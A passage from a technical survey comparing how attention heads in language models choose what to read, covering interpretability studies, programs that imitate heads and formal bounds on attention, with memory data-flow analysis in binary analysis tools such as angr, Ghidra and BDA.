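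Weakening the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Weakening it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, so the feature caused errors by changing where those heads attended. The explanation is less complete on the key side. Weakening "harm detection" on the right answer did not reliably help, while strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. Error terms also interacted with the refusal feature in ways that Goel and colleagues had not worked out.

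### Heads that attend on a match or a mismatch

In the first two examples, attention selects a position and the OV circuit copies what is there. The third works differently. Asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Haiku says "Yes". It says "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red".

Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. A "plausible properties of things" feature was active for yellow and a "discordant statements" feature for red. Both got strong input from features on "banana", but those input features did not explain the different results.

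The edges for yellow ran through heads that Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, and those for red ran through discordance heads. Both kinds compute their query from the colour and read the word "banana". The yellow-banana interaction raises the concordance heads' score for "banana" and lowers the discordance heads' score, and the red-banana interaction does the reverse. The table shows the effect with invented scores of 3 and −3 for "banana" and 0 for a single alternative position.

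| Colour in the question | Concordance head's weight on "banana" | Discordance head's weight on "banana" | Feature written |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 0.95 | 0.05 | "plausible properties of things" |
| red | 0.05 | 0.95 | "discordant statements" |

Each kind of head writes its own message when it reads "banana", so the outcome of the comparison depends on which heads read the word and hardly at all on the content they find there. A trace that records only the positions read would show a read of "banana" in both cases and miss the difference.

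The closest equivalent in a program is a branch:

```
      mov eax, 0         ; assume a mismatch
      cmp ecx, edx       ; compare the two codes
      jne done           ; leave if they differ
      mov eax, 1         ; record a match
done:
```

The result in `eax` is always one of two constants. Neither comes from `ecx` or `edx`, but which one it is depends entirely on the comparison. Program analysts call this a control dependence. A transformer has no branches, so here the attention weights select the value, as the jump does in the program.

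Kamath and colleagues tested this on the yellow prompt by changing the heads' queries, strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of just one head of either kind could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. This may be because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

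The same heads also helped to check sums. Haiku outputs "Yes" for "18+5=23?" and "No" when the 5 is changed to a 6. At "23", the query contains a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5, and the heads compare this feature with the second number of the sum. Again, there was no clear evidence that the model first computed the answer.

The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ are consistent with this account, as they tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. For induction heads, positive eigenvalues indicated that tokens match themselves. This check doesn't use features, so the result can't come from how people labeled them.

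When Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand", a limited set of heads turns "small" features into "large" ones. In the original study, researchers suspected that such heads existed but could not confirm it or explain what made them active on this prompt. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "opposite" features on the query side, the model was much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict "petit" or synonyms such as "faible". Weakening the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. The word "opposite" helps determine whether these heads read "petit", and their OV circuits then change its meaning.

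### What the scores leave out

QK attributions explain a head's attention scores, but softmax makes each position's weight depend on the other positions' scores too. Suppose a head gives a score of 5 to position A, 3 to position B and 0 to a third. B's weight is 0.12. Without A, B's score and its attributions are the same, but its weight is 0.95. Luger and colleagues note that a head could therefore read A if it is present and B otherwise, and that their analysis of single pairs of positions would not show this.

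Luger and colleagues also found a head that attends to a city listed under the wrong country. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others. In the head's weights, after subtracting averages, a country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. The foreign city therefore gets the most attention mainly because the head suppresses attention to the other four. A list of attributions for the foreign city alone would leave out most of this explanation.

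Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions, including negative ones, for every source position, but they still have to find the important suppressive effects by manual inspection. ACC++ avoids this problem because it works with the softmax weight itself.

The error terms are a second gap. An analyst can measure their contribution to the score, as with any other component, but can't interpret it. If they provide most of a score, the features explain little of it.

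Another difficulty with interventions is that other heads can compensate. In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get the effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a head in a later layer starts attending to it. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they were not altering, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. This resembles the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. In a program, by contrast, removing the only load from an address does not cause another instruction to load from it.

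A head loading measures what a head contributed on one run, with every other head reading where it did, so it can't predict the effect of removing the head. Removal may have a much smaller effect because other heads change where they read. An experimenter who alters one head and sees no change in the output therefore can't conclude that the head was irrelevant. Freezing the other heads prevents them from responding as they would in the real model.

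### Extensions to other models

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Haiku because Anthropic has not published its weights, but similar tools exist for open models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, report that the research group OpenMOSS has added attention to circuit tracing. Users can generate graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B and see which query and key features contributed most to a read, individually and in pairs.

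These graphs replace each attention layer with Low-Rank Sparse Attention, a method from *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The method trains many simpler attention units to stand in for the original layer, aiming to separate behaviours that are spread over several heads. Each unit writes in a single direction, which makes its output easier to interpret. Luger and colleagues point out that the units' QK circuits are still complicated, and that a behaviour such as copying arbitrary tokens gets split across many units. The graphs explain how the replacement units select positions to read, and the original heads may select them differently.

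Another approach changes the model so that there are fewer reads to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse, so that most pairs of positions contribute exactly nothing. Accounting for 90% of the attribution between features took, on average, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original. An analyst can rule out the inactive pairs before computing any attributions, which isn't possible with ordinary softmax weights. The explanation applies to the retrained model, and the original may read from different positions.

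Researchers still freeze attention patterns when they aren't studying why heads attend to particular positions. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces how a model builds the concepts that simple classifiers detect in its activations, and it treats attention as a constant in its attribution graphs. The edges in these graphs can show which earlier features a concept was built from, given where the heads attended on that prompt, but not whether the heads would have attended elsewhere on a different prompt.

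## How often predictions are right: binary analysers and programs that imitate attention heads

QK attributions explain a head's read after the model has run, whereas a prediction must identify the read in advance, for a text or program run the predictor has not seen. Researchers have measured how often such predictions are right for tools that analyze machine code and for short programs that imitate attention heads.

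### Three measures of accuracy

Suppose a function has four data flows, each a pair of instructions in which one stores a value in memory and the other later loads it. A tool reports five flows, and three of them are real.

- Precision is the share of reported flows that are real, here 3/5 or 0.6.
- Recall is the share of real flows that the tool reports, here 3/4 or 0.75. A sound analysis has a recall of 1, whatever its precision.
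- Overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), is the number of flows in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. There are four real flows and two false ones, so the overlap is 3/6 or 0.5.

Attention weights are shares, so their overlap uses the smaller and the larger of each pair of weights. If $A$ contains a head's real weights and $\hat A$ the predicted ones,

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,\hat A)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}.$$

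For example, suppose a head gives three source positions weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the prediction is 1, 0 and 0. The smaller values at each position sum to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54.

At each reading position, the real weights sum to one and so do the predicted weights, so the smaller and larger values together sum to two. If $m$ is the average share of the weight that the prediction puts in the right place, the overlap is $m/(2-m)$. An overlap of 0.70 means that about 82% of the weight is in the right place.

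### Three tools on known data flows

In *Data Flows in You*, Weideman and colleagues (2025) tested three open-source machine-code analysis tools: angr, Ghidra and Miasm. They looked only at data flows within a single function and sorted them by where the function gets its pointers. A stack pointer is an offset from the stack register, and a global pointer is a fixed address or an offset from the current instruction. A heap pointer comes from a call that allocates memory, and a foreign pointer comes from the function's caller.

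They generated 215,072 small C test cases, each built around one store and one load, and compiled them with various settings into 277,072 different binaries. Because they constructed the code, they knew whether data flowed from the store to the load on every run (an unconditional flow), never did (impossible) or might do so (possible). A store to a global variable followed by a load through a pointer supplied by the caller is a possible flow, since the caller may have passed that variable's address.

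The table shows how often each tool reported a flow in the test cases with a definite answer. A perfect tool would have 100% in every unconditional row and 0% in every impossible row.

| Origin of both pointers | True answer | Test cases | angr | Ghidra | Miasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign | unconditional | 158 | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Foreign | impossible | 72 | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Global | unconditional | 170 | 100% | 6% | 31% |
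| Global | impossible | 3,726 | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Heap | unconditional | 376 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Heap | impossible | 12,988 | 100% | 0% | 19% |
| Stack | unconditional | 115 | 100% | 0% | 93% |
| Stack | impossible | 3,552 | 20% | 0% | 4% |

When angr can't determine an address, it substitutes a constant hard-coded in its own source. All unknown addresses then look equal, so angr reports every heap flow, whether or not the flow is real. Weideman and colleagues concluded that Ghidra, by contrast, does no alias analysis and assumes that all addresses differ, apart from a few global ones. The two older methods that Balakrishnan and Reps compared with value-set analysis also failed in these two opposite ways.

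Miasm compares the written form of the two address expressions. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it fails when the compiler puts the same address in two different registers.

### Six real programs

Weideman and colleagues then studied six real programs: the file utilities `chmod`, `cp` and `ls`, the Apache web server, a JavaScript interpreter and a JSON parser. They ran each project's test suite and recorded the flows from stores to the loads that read their values. For each program, they kept the five functions with the most flows, which gave 2,584 flows in all.

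| Tool | Observed flows reported | Other flows reported | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| angr | 1,014 | 7,087 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Ghidra | 78 | 2,053 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Miasm | 563 | 291 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| angr with three changes | 2,569 | 5,351 | 0.32 | 0.99 |

The precision figures are lower bounds, because a flow that never occurred in the test suites may occur on some other input. Even Ghidra's 78 successes are doubtful, because inspection showed that they linked artificial operations that Ghidra inserts when it translates machine code. Miasm exceeded a 100 GB memory limit on 6 of the 30 functions according to the text of *Data Flows in You*, but on 13 according to its list of running times.

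angr found every unconditional flow in the small test cases but only 39% of the flows in real programs. Much of the difference comes from function calls. When Weideman and colleagues put a call between the store and the load in their small cases, angr reported none of the 859 flows. The function that the code calls might have overwritten the stored value, so the right answer is uncertain, and angr drops the flow.

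### Three changes to angr

Each of the three changes that produced the last row of the table adds an assumption about how compiled code behaves.

A call instruction pushes a return address, which moves the stack pointer. The matching return moves it back, but that instruction is in the called function, which is outside the analysis. The modified angr therefore restores the pointer and assumes that the called function left the caller's stack frame intact.

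Another concerns memory that the other function can reach through its arguments. The modified angr identifies these arguments from the calling convention, which specifies the registers that carry them, and assumes that the function does not modify the memory they point to.

The last change makes angr substitute a constant only for the unknown register in an address, not for the whole address, so `[rsi]` and `[rsi+1]` remain different. With this change, the number of impossible heap flows it reported fell from 12,988 to 3,877.

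None of these assumptions is sound. Programs often pass a function a pointer to write through, and the function then overwrites the old value, but the modified angr still reports the flow. Two registers can also hold addresses that become equal once the code adds different offsets to them, and the modified tool would miss that flow. It missed only 15 of the 2,584 observed flows, so such coincidences were rare in these functions.

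However, the result provides little evidence about the heap, because about 94% of the observed flows (2,427) ran between two stack accesses and only six ran between two heap accesses. Value-set analysis also handles stack-to-stack flows best.

A known bug in the image library `openjpeg2` shows why flows across calls matter. The vulnerable function reads a four-byte mask from a file one byte at a time. After each byte, it stores the partial result in a field at `[rax+0x28]`, calls a function to fetch the next byte, and reloads the partial result. The original angr missed all the flows between these stores and loads, so an analyst could not use it to trace where a mask value of zero came from. The modified version found all of them. It also found 36 more flows in one vulnerable function of the network library `c-ares` and 27 more in another.

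Another comparison ranked the tools differently. *When Machine Learning Meets Vulnerability Discovery* (2025) reports that the team that built BinHunter, a tool for locating vulnerabilities, compared data flows from angr and Ghidra, using debug symbols to relate them to source code, and chose Ghidra. The results may differ partly because Weideman and colleagues had limited Ghidra to its first simplification pass, so that each flow would still map to an instruction.

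Tools do no better at finding the targets of indirect calls. In *iResolveX* (2026), average recall on nine benchmark programs was 16% for the disassembler IDA, 12% for Ghidra and 31% for the slower of two angr modes, which did not finish on the compiler `gcc`. A tool that misses a target also misses every load and store in the code there.

### Sampling paths instead of covering them

In *BDA*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2019) accepted some loss of soundness from the start and tried to keep it small. Value-set analysis merges paths, so its sets can contain addresses that no path produces. Over a long program these errors accumulate until many loads seem able to read any address. In their tests, most public implementations of value-set analysis failed to run on many programs in a standard benchmark.

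The tool BDA instead samples paths through the whole program and analyzes each one separately, keeping a single value for each step and choosing random values for the program's inputs. It then pools the results to work out which loads depend on which stores.

This can work because the same dependence usually shows up on many paths. A program with $n$ statements has on the order of $n^2$ possible dependences but up to $2^n$ paths. In one of their small examples, a given dependence shows up on three of the four paths, so a few random paths would probably include one of those three.

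The paths have to be sampled evenly, though. Suppose a function makes five checks in a row, returns early if any check fails, and otherwise performs the load of interest. Choosing each branch by a fair coin toss reaches the load once in 32 tries on average. The function has only six paths, so BDA, which gives each path the same chance, reaches it about once in six.

Some dependences also need a particular input. If a program writes to `val[i]` and then reads `val[j]`, and the user supplies both indices, the load depends on the store only when they are equal. If each index takes one of $c$ values with equal probability, one run shows this with probability $1/c$, and $n$ runs show it at least once with probability

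$$1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{c}\Big)^{n}.$$

With 100 possible values and 300 runs, the probability is about 0.95.

Zhang and colleagues ran the benchmark programs on standard inputs and found that BDA had missed 0.19% of the dependences that occurred. BDA reported about one sixth as many dependences as value-set analysis on the programs where value-set analysis finished, and one 75th as many as Alto, which implements the register-only method of Debray and his colleagues. BDA found an average of 767 indirect call targets, compared with 4 for IDA.

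Its guarantee is probabilistic and holds only under certain assumptions. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is enough for studying malware, where a few missed dependences hardly affect the findings and thousands of false ones waste an analyst's time. A tool that rewrites programs automatically needs a stronger guarantee, because one missed dependence could change a program's behaviour.

### Programs that predict attention patterns

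Studies of attention heads also rely on samples. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, recorded the attention weights of every head in four models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. For each head, they gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the strongest weights and asked it to write a Python function that computes the head's whole table of weights from the sentence alone. They scored each function by its overlap with the real weights, showed Claude the function's best and worst cases, and let Claude revise it once. The whole library of functions cost about $150.

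The functions take only text as input, not queries or keys, although they can use standard software that labels grammar. In one example, a GPT-2 head, most tokens put more than 97% of their attention weight on themselves, so a one-line rule is nearly right. An earlier project page, *ViewLLM* by Hayes, Andreas and Li, shows three slightly longer rules. The first reads the next token, the second reads the words that a grammar parser connects to the current one, and the third reads the punctuation still to come. All three can read later tokens, so they suit a model like BERT but not one that predicts text from left to right.

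Three of the four models read from left to right: GPT-2 small, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and Llama with 3 billion. Hayes and colleagues report figures for the programs' fit that don't agree. The abstract gives a median overlap "as high as 70%". The main text gives mean overlaps of 69%, 74% and 79% for the three models, in that order, while the appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. For GPT-2, mean overlaps of 69% and 61% correspond to about 82% and 76% of the attention weight in the right place. The abstract also mentions fewer than 1,000 programs, but the description of the method counts 1,664, one for each head in the four models.

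These averages use the best program in the library for each head. Claude had written that program for a different head in 95.8% of cases in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama. With the programs written for them, the heads had average overlaps of only 0.46 in GPT-2 and 0.28 in TinyLlama. So Claude's program for an individual head was often a poor fit, but a few general programs fit many heads. A program chosen this way predicts where a head reads, but it may not be the rule the head computes, because it only had to score higher than the alternatives.

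BERT was the hardest model to predict. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to its ability to read in both directions, which makes its attention patterns more complex. A substantial fraction of heads across the models had overlaps below 60%. In GPT-2, heads in later layers were generally easier to predict than those in earlier ones.

Hayes and colleagues also put the programs into the models. They replaced a head's attention weights with the predicted ones and kept its values, so the program determined where the head read and the network still supplied what it copied. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose by as little as 16% on average, equivalent to an increase of about 0.15 in the loss. They replaced the heads that the programs predicted best first, so this result can't be extended to the other three quarters.

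### Heads that rest on the first token

Like the induction heads in small models, many heads rest on the first token when nothing matches. A program that fits such a head needs no knowledge of the text:

```
def first_token(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    weights = zeros(n, n)   # one row per reading position
    weights[:, 0] = 1       # every position reads token 0
    return weights
```

Suppose a head finds a match at one reading position in ten and puts all its weight on the matching token there. At the other nine, it puts 0.95 of its weight on the first token. The program above places 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of the weight correctly, so its overlap is 0.75. That is above the average Hayes and colleagues report for GPT-2, even though the program misses every read that carries information.

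Heads like this raise the reported scores. First-token programs fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads well, though Hayes and colleagues note that such heads may do something else on some tokens. They don't report an average without these heads, so the size of the effect is unknown.

In the replacement experiment, Hayes and colleagues compared replacing heads with programs to removing the same heads by setting their output to zero. In TinyLlama, the two methods did equally well until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or removed. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the heads replaced earliest are mostly ones that attend to the first token and that the model hardly needs. In GPT-2 and Llama, the programs did better than removal however many heads were replaced, so they preserve something useful in those models.

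Replacing heads with programs from the wrong category was far worse than removing the heads. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced. When a wrong program directs a resting head's attention to ordinary words, the head copies information it otherwise wouldn't, and that information affects later layers.

They also tested whether models with replaced heads could still answer multiple-choice questions, a kind of text the programs were not written for. Accuracy on six sets of questions did not fall significantly until 30–40% of the heads were replaced. But removing the heads gave nearly the same accuracy as replacing them until about half were removed in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Each accuracy figure is based on 200 questions, so its standard error is about 3.5 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%, which is too large for these tests to detect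 small losses.

### Heads that behave differently on other texts

A program that fits a head on simple stories may fail on other kinds of text. The *ViewLLM* page listed as an open question whether heads keep the same function for all kinds of sentences. Luger and colleagues found several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seem to have one function on a narrow task but more than one on a broad mixture of texts.

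An earlier study found a head that helps the model track line length by reading from one line break to the previous one. On broad text, the same head also reads from later pieces of long words and years to earlier ones, such as from "ability" to "interpret", or from "776" to "1" in 1776. These three behaviours account for most of what Luger and colleagues saw the head do. A program written only from line-break examples would miss the behaviours on words and years.

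Even the rule for years was partly wrong. The attention patterns and the QK attributions both suggested that it covers all years from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. None of their earlier examples had shown this limit.

The head that selects the correct answer in multiple-choice questions is harder to describe. None of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. It also read the relevant content in dialogues and sentiment classification, and the features that made it do so differed between kinds of text. Luger and colleagues think its single general behaviour is to find whatever the model is about to repeat, but they are not fully convinced because they have no description precise enough to test against every example. A program would be precise enough, but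 someone would have to write one that recognizes relevant content in any text.

The head that attends to a city listed under the wrong country shows how much a program may have to compute to imitate a head. In one ordinary text, it put 0.87 of its attention weight from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" on the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

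The word "a" itself doesn't indicate that the head will read it, so a rule that compares only the two tokens can't predict the read. The text does determine the read, but a program that predicts it from the text would also have to work out what the earlier head copies.

### Why the two sets of scores are not comparable

The overlap formula, applied to the flows in real programs, gives about 0.10 for angr, 0.20 for Miasm and 0.32 for the modified angr, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for attention heads. The scores reward different kinds of prediction, so they don't show that attention is easier to predict than memory access.

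A load might read variable `x` on 99 runs out of 100 and `y` on the other, and an attention head might read position X on 99 texts out of 100 and position Y on the other. For each, one prediction includes only the usual source, and another includes both sources with equal weight.

| Prediction | Scored as data flows | Scored as attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Only the usual source | precision 1, recall 0.5 | overlap 0.98 |
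| Both sources equally | precision 1, recall 1 | overlap 0.33 |

The data-flow score counts every read that can happen on any run, so a rare read matters as much as a common one. The attention score weighs each read by how often and how strongly it occurs in the sample. Missing a rare read would be dangerous for someone checking a program for attacks, since an attacker would look for the input that triggers it.

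Attention heads and programs also differ in how completely the correct answers are known. An experimenter can record a head's exact weights on every sampled text, so a wrong prediction is certainly wrong for that text. Test runs of a program show only some of its possible flows, so a reported flow that never occurred in them may still be possible. Precision also depends on the mix of test cases. The table of small test cases contains 819 unconditional flows and 20,338 impossible ones, so angr's precision over all of them would be about 6%, but it would be much higher with equal numbers of each.

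The Python functions receive the text on which the head is running. angr does not receive the program's input, because if the input were known, an analyst could run the program and record every address. Running the model on a text likewise gives the exact attention weights, so a Python function is useful mainly as an explanation, or for texts on which nobody has run the model. Neither a good average on a sample nor BDA's probability is a guarantee over all inputs.

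Researchers could make the measures more comparable by counting every read that gets more than, say, a tenth of a head's weight as a flow. They could then leave out the first token and compute the recall of the existing programs over many kinds of text. The invented head above, with its overlap of 0.75, would have a recall of zero.

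## Proving where a head can read: bounds on attention

A sound analysis of attention would give, for each source position, a lower and an upper bound on the attention weight that hold for every text in a set, not only for a sample. With a threshold of, say, a tenth of the total weight, a head may read a position if the upper bound is above the threshold, and it must read the position if the lower bound is.

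For texts of a fixed length, exact bounds on attention can always be computed in principle. The vocabulary is finite, so an analyst could run the model on every possible text and record the smallest and largest weight at each position. No such method can settle aliasing in programs, which is undecidable. The obstacle for attention is computing time, because a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^n$ texts of length $n$. With 64 tokens and a length of four, there are about 16.8 million texts, which a computer can work through. With 50,000 tokens and a length of ten, there are about 10⁴⁷. For the 2,048-token texts that the models of Elhage and colleagues could read, the number of texts has more than 9,600 digits. A practical analysis therefore has to cover many texts with one calculation.

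### Bounds from score intervals

Suppose an analyst knows only an interval for each attention score. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{s_t}$ gives the weight of a target position $t$ as

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{m \ne t} e^{\,s_m - s_t}} .$$

Raising the target's own score shrinks every term in the sum, so the weight rises. Raising any other score enlarges one term, so the weight falls. The weight is therefore smallest when the target's score is at the bottom of its interval and all the others are at the top, and largest in the opposite case. If position $j$ has a score between $\ell_j$ and $u_j$, then

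$$\frac{e^{\ell_t}}{e^{\ell_t} + \sum_{m \ne t} e^{u_m}} \;\le\; \alpha_t \;\le\; \frac{e^{u_t}}{e^{u_t} + \sum_{m \ne t} e^{\ell_m}} .$$

The table applies this to a head with four source positions.

| Target's score | Each of the other three scores | Smallest weight on the target | Largest weight on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 0 to 1 | 54.6 / 62.8 = 0.87 | 148.4 / 151.4 = 0.98 |
| 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 | 1 / 446.2 = 0.002 | 148.4 / 151.4 = 0.98 |

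With the narrow intervals, no other position can get an attention weight above 0.05, so the analysis proves that the head must read the target and reads nothing else above the threshold. With the wide intervals, all four positions have the same bounds, so the result is sound but uninformative, like the infinite bound that widening gave for the array pointer.

The bound also weakens as the text gets longer. Suppose the target's score is always at least 3 above every other score. Its weight is then at least 0.87 with four source positions, 0.17 with 100 and 0.01 with 2,048. Guaranteeing 0.87 with 2,048 positions would take a gap of about 9.5.

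Such bounds could turn an induction head's addressing rule into a guaranteed minimum weight on the match. In the A B C A example, invented scores of 8, 4 and 0 gave the match a weight of 0.98. If an analyst could prove that the terms left out of the matching rule never move any score by more than 1, the match would be guaranteed a weight of at least 0.87. In a 2,048-token text with one match, the guaranteed minimum would be only 0.16, compared with a weight of 0.59 without those terms.

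### What the head can return

Someone tracing information also needs to know what the head can copy. Suppose the four positions hold the values 10, 20, 30 and 40, and position 1 is the target with the narrow interval. Multiplying each value by its smallest and largest possible weight, then adding the products, gives an output between 9.3 and 13.9. The output can't actually be below 10, the smallest value. The lower bound is too low because the calculation lets the weights vary independently, although they must sum to one.

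*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) shows how to compute the range exactly. When the other scores stay fixed, raising one score moves the output steadily towards that position's value, so the extremes occur with every score at either the top or the bottom of its interval. For four positions this leaves 16 combinations, and sorting the values reduces them to five. The output is smallest when the positions with the lowest values get their highest scores and the rest get their lowest, so only the dividing point remains to be found. In the example, the output lies between 10.4 and 12.6.

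They also prove that no sound method can give a narrower range from the score intervals and the values alone. A better bound needs to use how the scores vary together, or the relationship between a position's score and its value, which are computed from the same vector.

Even an exact range for this output can lead to wide bounds on attention weights one layer later. If a later head's score is twice this output, the score can vary by 4.4. If two source positions have scores that vary independently over the same range of 4.4, each can get anything from 1% to 99% of the weight. An imprecise load has a similar effect in value-set analysis when a program uses the loaded value as an address.

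### Scores that rise and fall together

Intervals discard any relation between the scores. Suppose an unknown amount between 0 and 5 is added to all four scores, and the target's score is always 4 higher than each of the others. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the target's weight is always 0.95. But the intervals are 4 to 9 for the target and 0 to 5 for the others, which allow any weight from 0.11 to 0.9996. The array program had the same problem when the analysis tracked the pointer and the loop counter separately.

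A zonotope is a description of a set that keeps such relations. It writes each uncertain number as a centre plus multiples of a few unknowns, each between −1 and 1, and different numbers can share the same unknowns. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines it as a sequence of affine forms with common generators, where the generators are the multipliers of the unknowns. In the example, one unknown $\varepsilon$ is enough:

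$$s_{\text{other}} = 2.5 + 2.5\,\varepsilon, \qquad s_{\text{target}} = 6.5 + 2.5\,\varepsilon, \qquad s_{\text{target}} - s_{\text{other}} = 4 .$$

The unknown cancels, and the weight formula gives exactly 0.95. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) uses this approach for softmax in learned controllers, subtracting the scores before applying any non-linear step. Its bounds held in all 200,000 random samples for each configuration tested. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues had already developed a sound treatment of softmax on sets for their tool DeepT in *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021), so the 2026 paper's claim that none existed is wrong.

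### Bounding the query-key product

Computing the score intervals means bounding a sum of products, each multiplying one number in the query by one number in the key, and both numbers can vary with the text. *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, which presented the first verification algorithm for transformers, identifies such non-linear steps and the dependence between positions as the main difficulties that attention adds.

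Verifiers usually replace each product with flat surfaces above and below it, because linear bounds are cheap to pass through later layers. Suppose the query number $q$ lies between $q_L$ and $q_U$, and the key number $k$ between $k_L$ and $k_U$. Since $(q - q_L)(k_U - k)$ can't be negative, multiplying it out gives an upper bound on $qk$, and $(q_U - q)(k - k_L)$ gives another:

$$qk \le k_U\, q + q_L\, k - q_L k_U, \qquad qk \le k_L\, q + q_U\, k - q_U k_L .$$

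Let $q$ lie between 1 and 3 and $k$ between 2 and 4. At $q = 3$ and $k = 2$, the product is 6, the left-hand bound is 10 and the right-hand bound is 6. At $q = 1$ and $k = 4$, the product is 4, the left-hand bound is 4 and the right-hand bound is 8. The smaller of the two is always the better bound, but it isn't a flat surface, and carrying both through every product would make the number of cases grow exponentially.

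*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) avoids this by expressing the smaller bound through ReLU, the function $\max(0, x)$. For two numbers $a$ and $b$, the smaller is $a - \max(0, a - b)$. ReLU is a common activation function in neural networks, so verifiers already have good linear bounds for it. The paper's tool, BuFFeT, either picks a bound for each product by a simple rule or searches for the best one with a numerical optimiser. For softmax, it separately bounds the exponentials, the reciprocal of their sum, and the product of the two.

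### Which inputs a certificate covers

These tools try to prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every input near a chosen one. They bound the attention weights as an intermediate step, but the final guarantee covers only the answer. The definition of "near" varies between studies.

Liu and colleagues let the vectors of selected words in a sentence move by up to a fixed distance. The resulting set is infinite, but most of its points correspond to no word, and it excludes any synonym whose vector is farther away. Bonaert and colleagues also certified sentences in which any word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. A 20-word sentence with three choices for each word has about 3.5 billion versions, and a single zonotope can cover them all. Bonaert and colleagues report high success rates on sentences for which checking every version would take 100 to 1,000 times longer. For sets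 defined by distance, *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* reports certified distances 28 times as large, on average, as the best earlier method could certify.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested image classifiers that use patches of a picture as tokens. For a model that tells handwritten zeros from ones using 16 patches, CROWN, a standard verifier, certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images when every pixel could change by up to 0.03. Replacing CROWN's treatment of softmax with the exact range raised this to 77.8%. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

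They also ran synthetic tests on longer inputs, with a change of 0.02. Their method certified 18% of cases with four source positions, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. Solving the softmax step exactly can't make up for input bounds that are too wide.

### Compact proofs for a head that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to cover every possible input instead of a neighbourhood. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only 16.8 million possible sequences, so a proof can be compared with the models' exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

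The head reads from the last position, attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Its QK circuit gives a 64-by-64 table of scores, like the vocabulary tables of the attention-only models. A single pattern accounts for nearly all of this table, since the largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13. Every row is almost the same, so the number at the last position hardly matters. Within a row, each increase of one in the source number raises the score by about 1.24, which multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4.

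If every step were exactly 1.24, an analyst could bound the weight for all sequences at once. The worst case has the other three numbers just below the largest, as in 39, 40, 39, 39. The largest number then gets

$$\frac{1}{1 + 3e^{-1.24}} \approx 0.53,$$

and if the others are all at least four lower, it gets at least 0.98. If the largest number occurs more than once, these bounds apply to its copies together. The real table departs slightly from this pattern, and the order of the numbers has a small effect on the scores, so a valid proof also has to limit these departures.

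Each of their proofs combines a calculation on the model's weights with a theorem that the result never exceeds the true accuracy. They compared 102 versions, measuring each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 0.999 |
| Check only groups of up to three distinct numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 0.953 |
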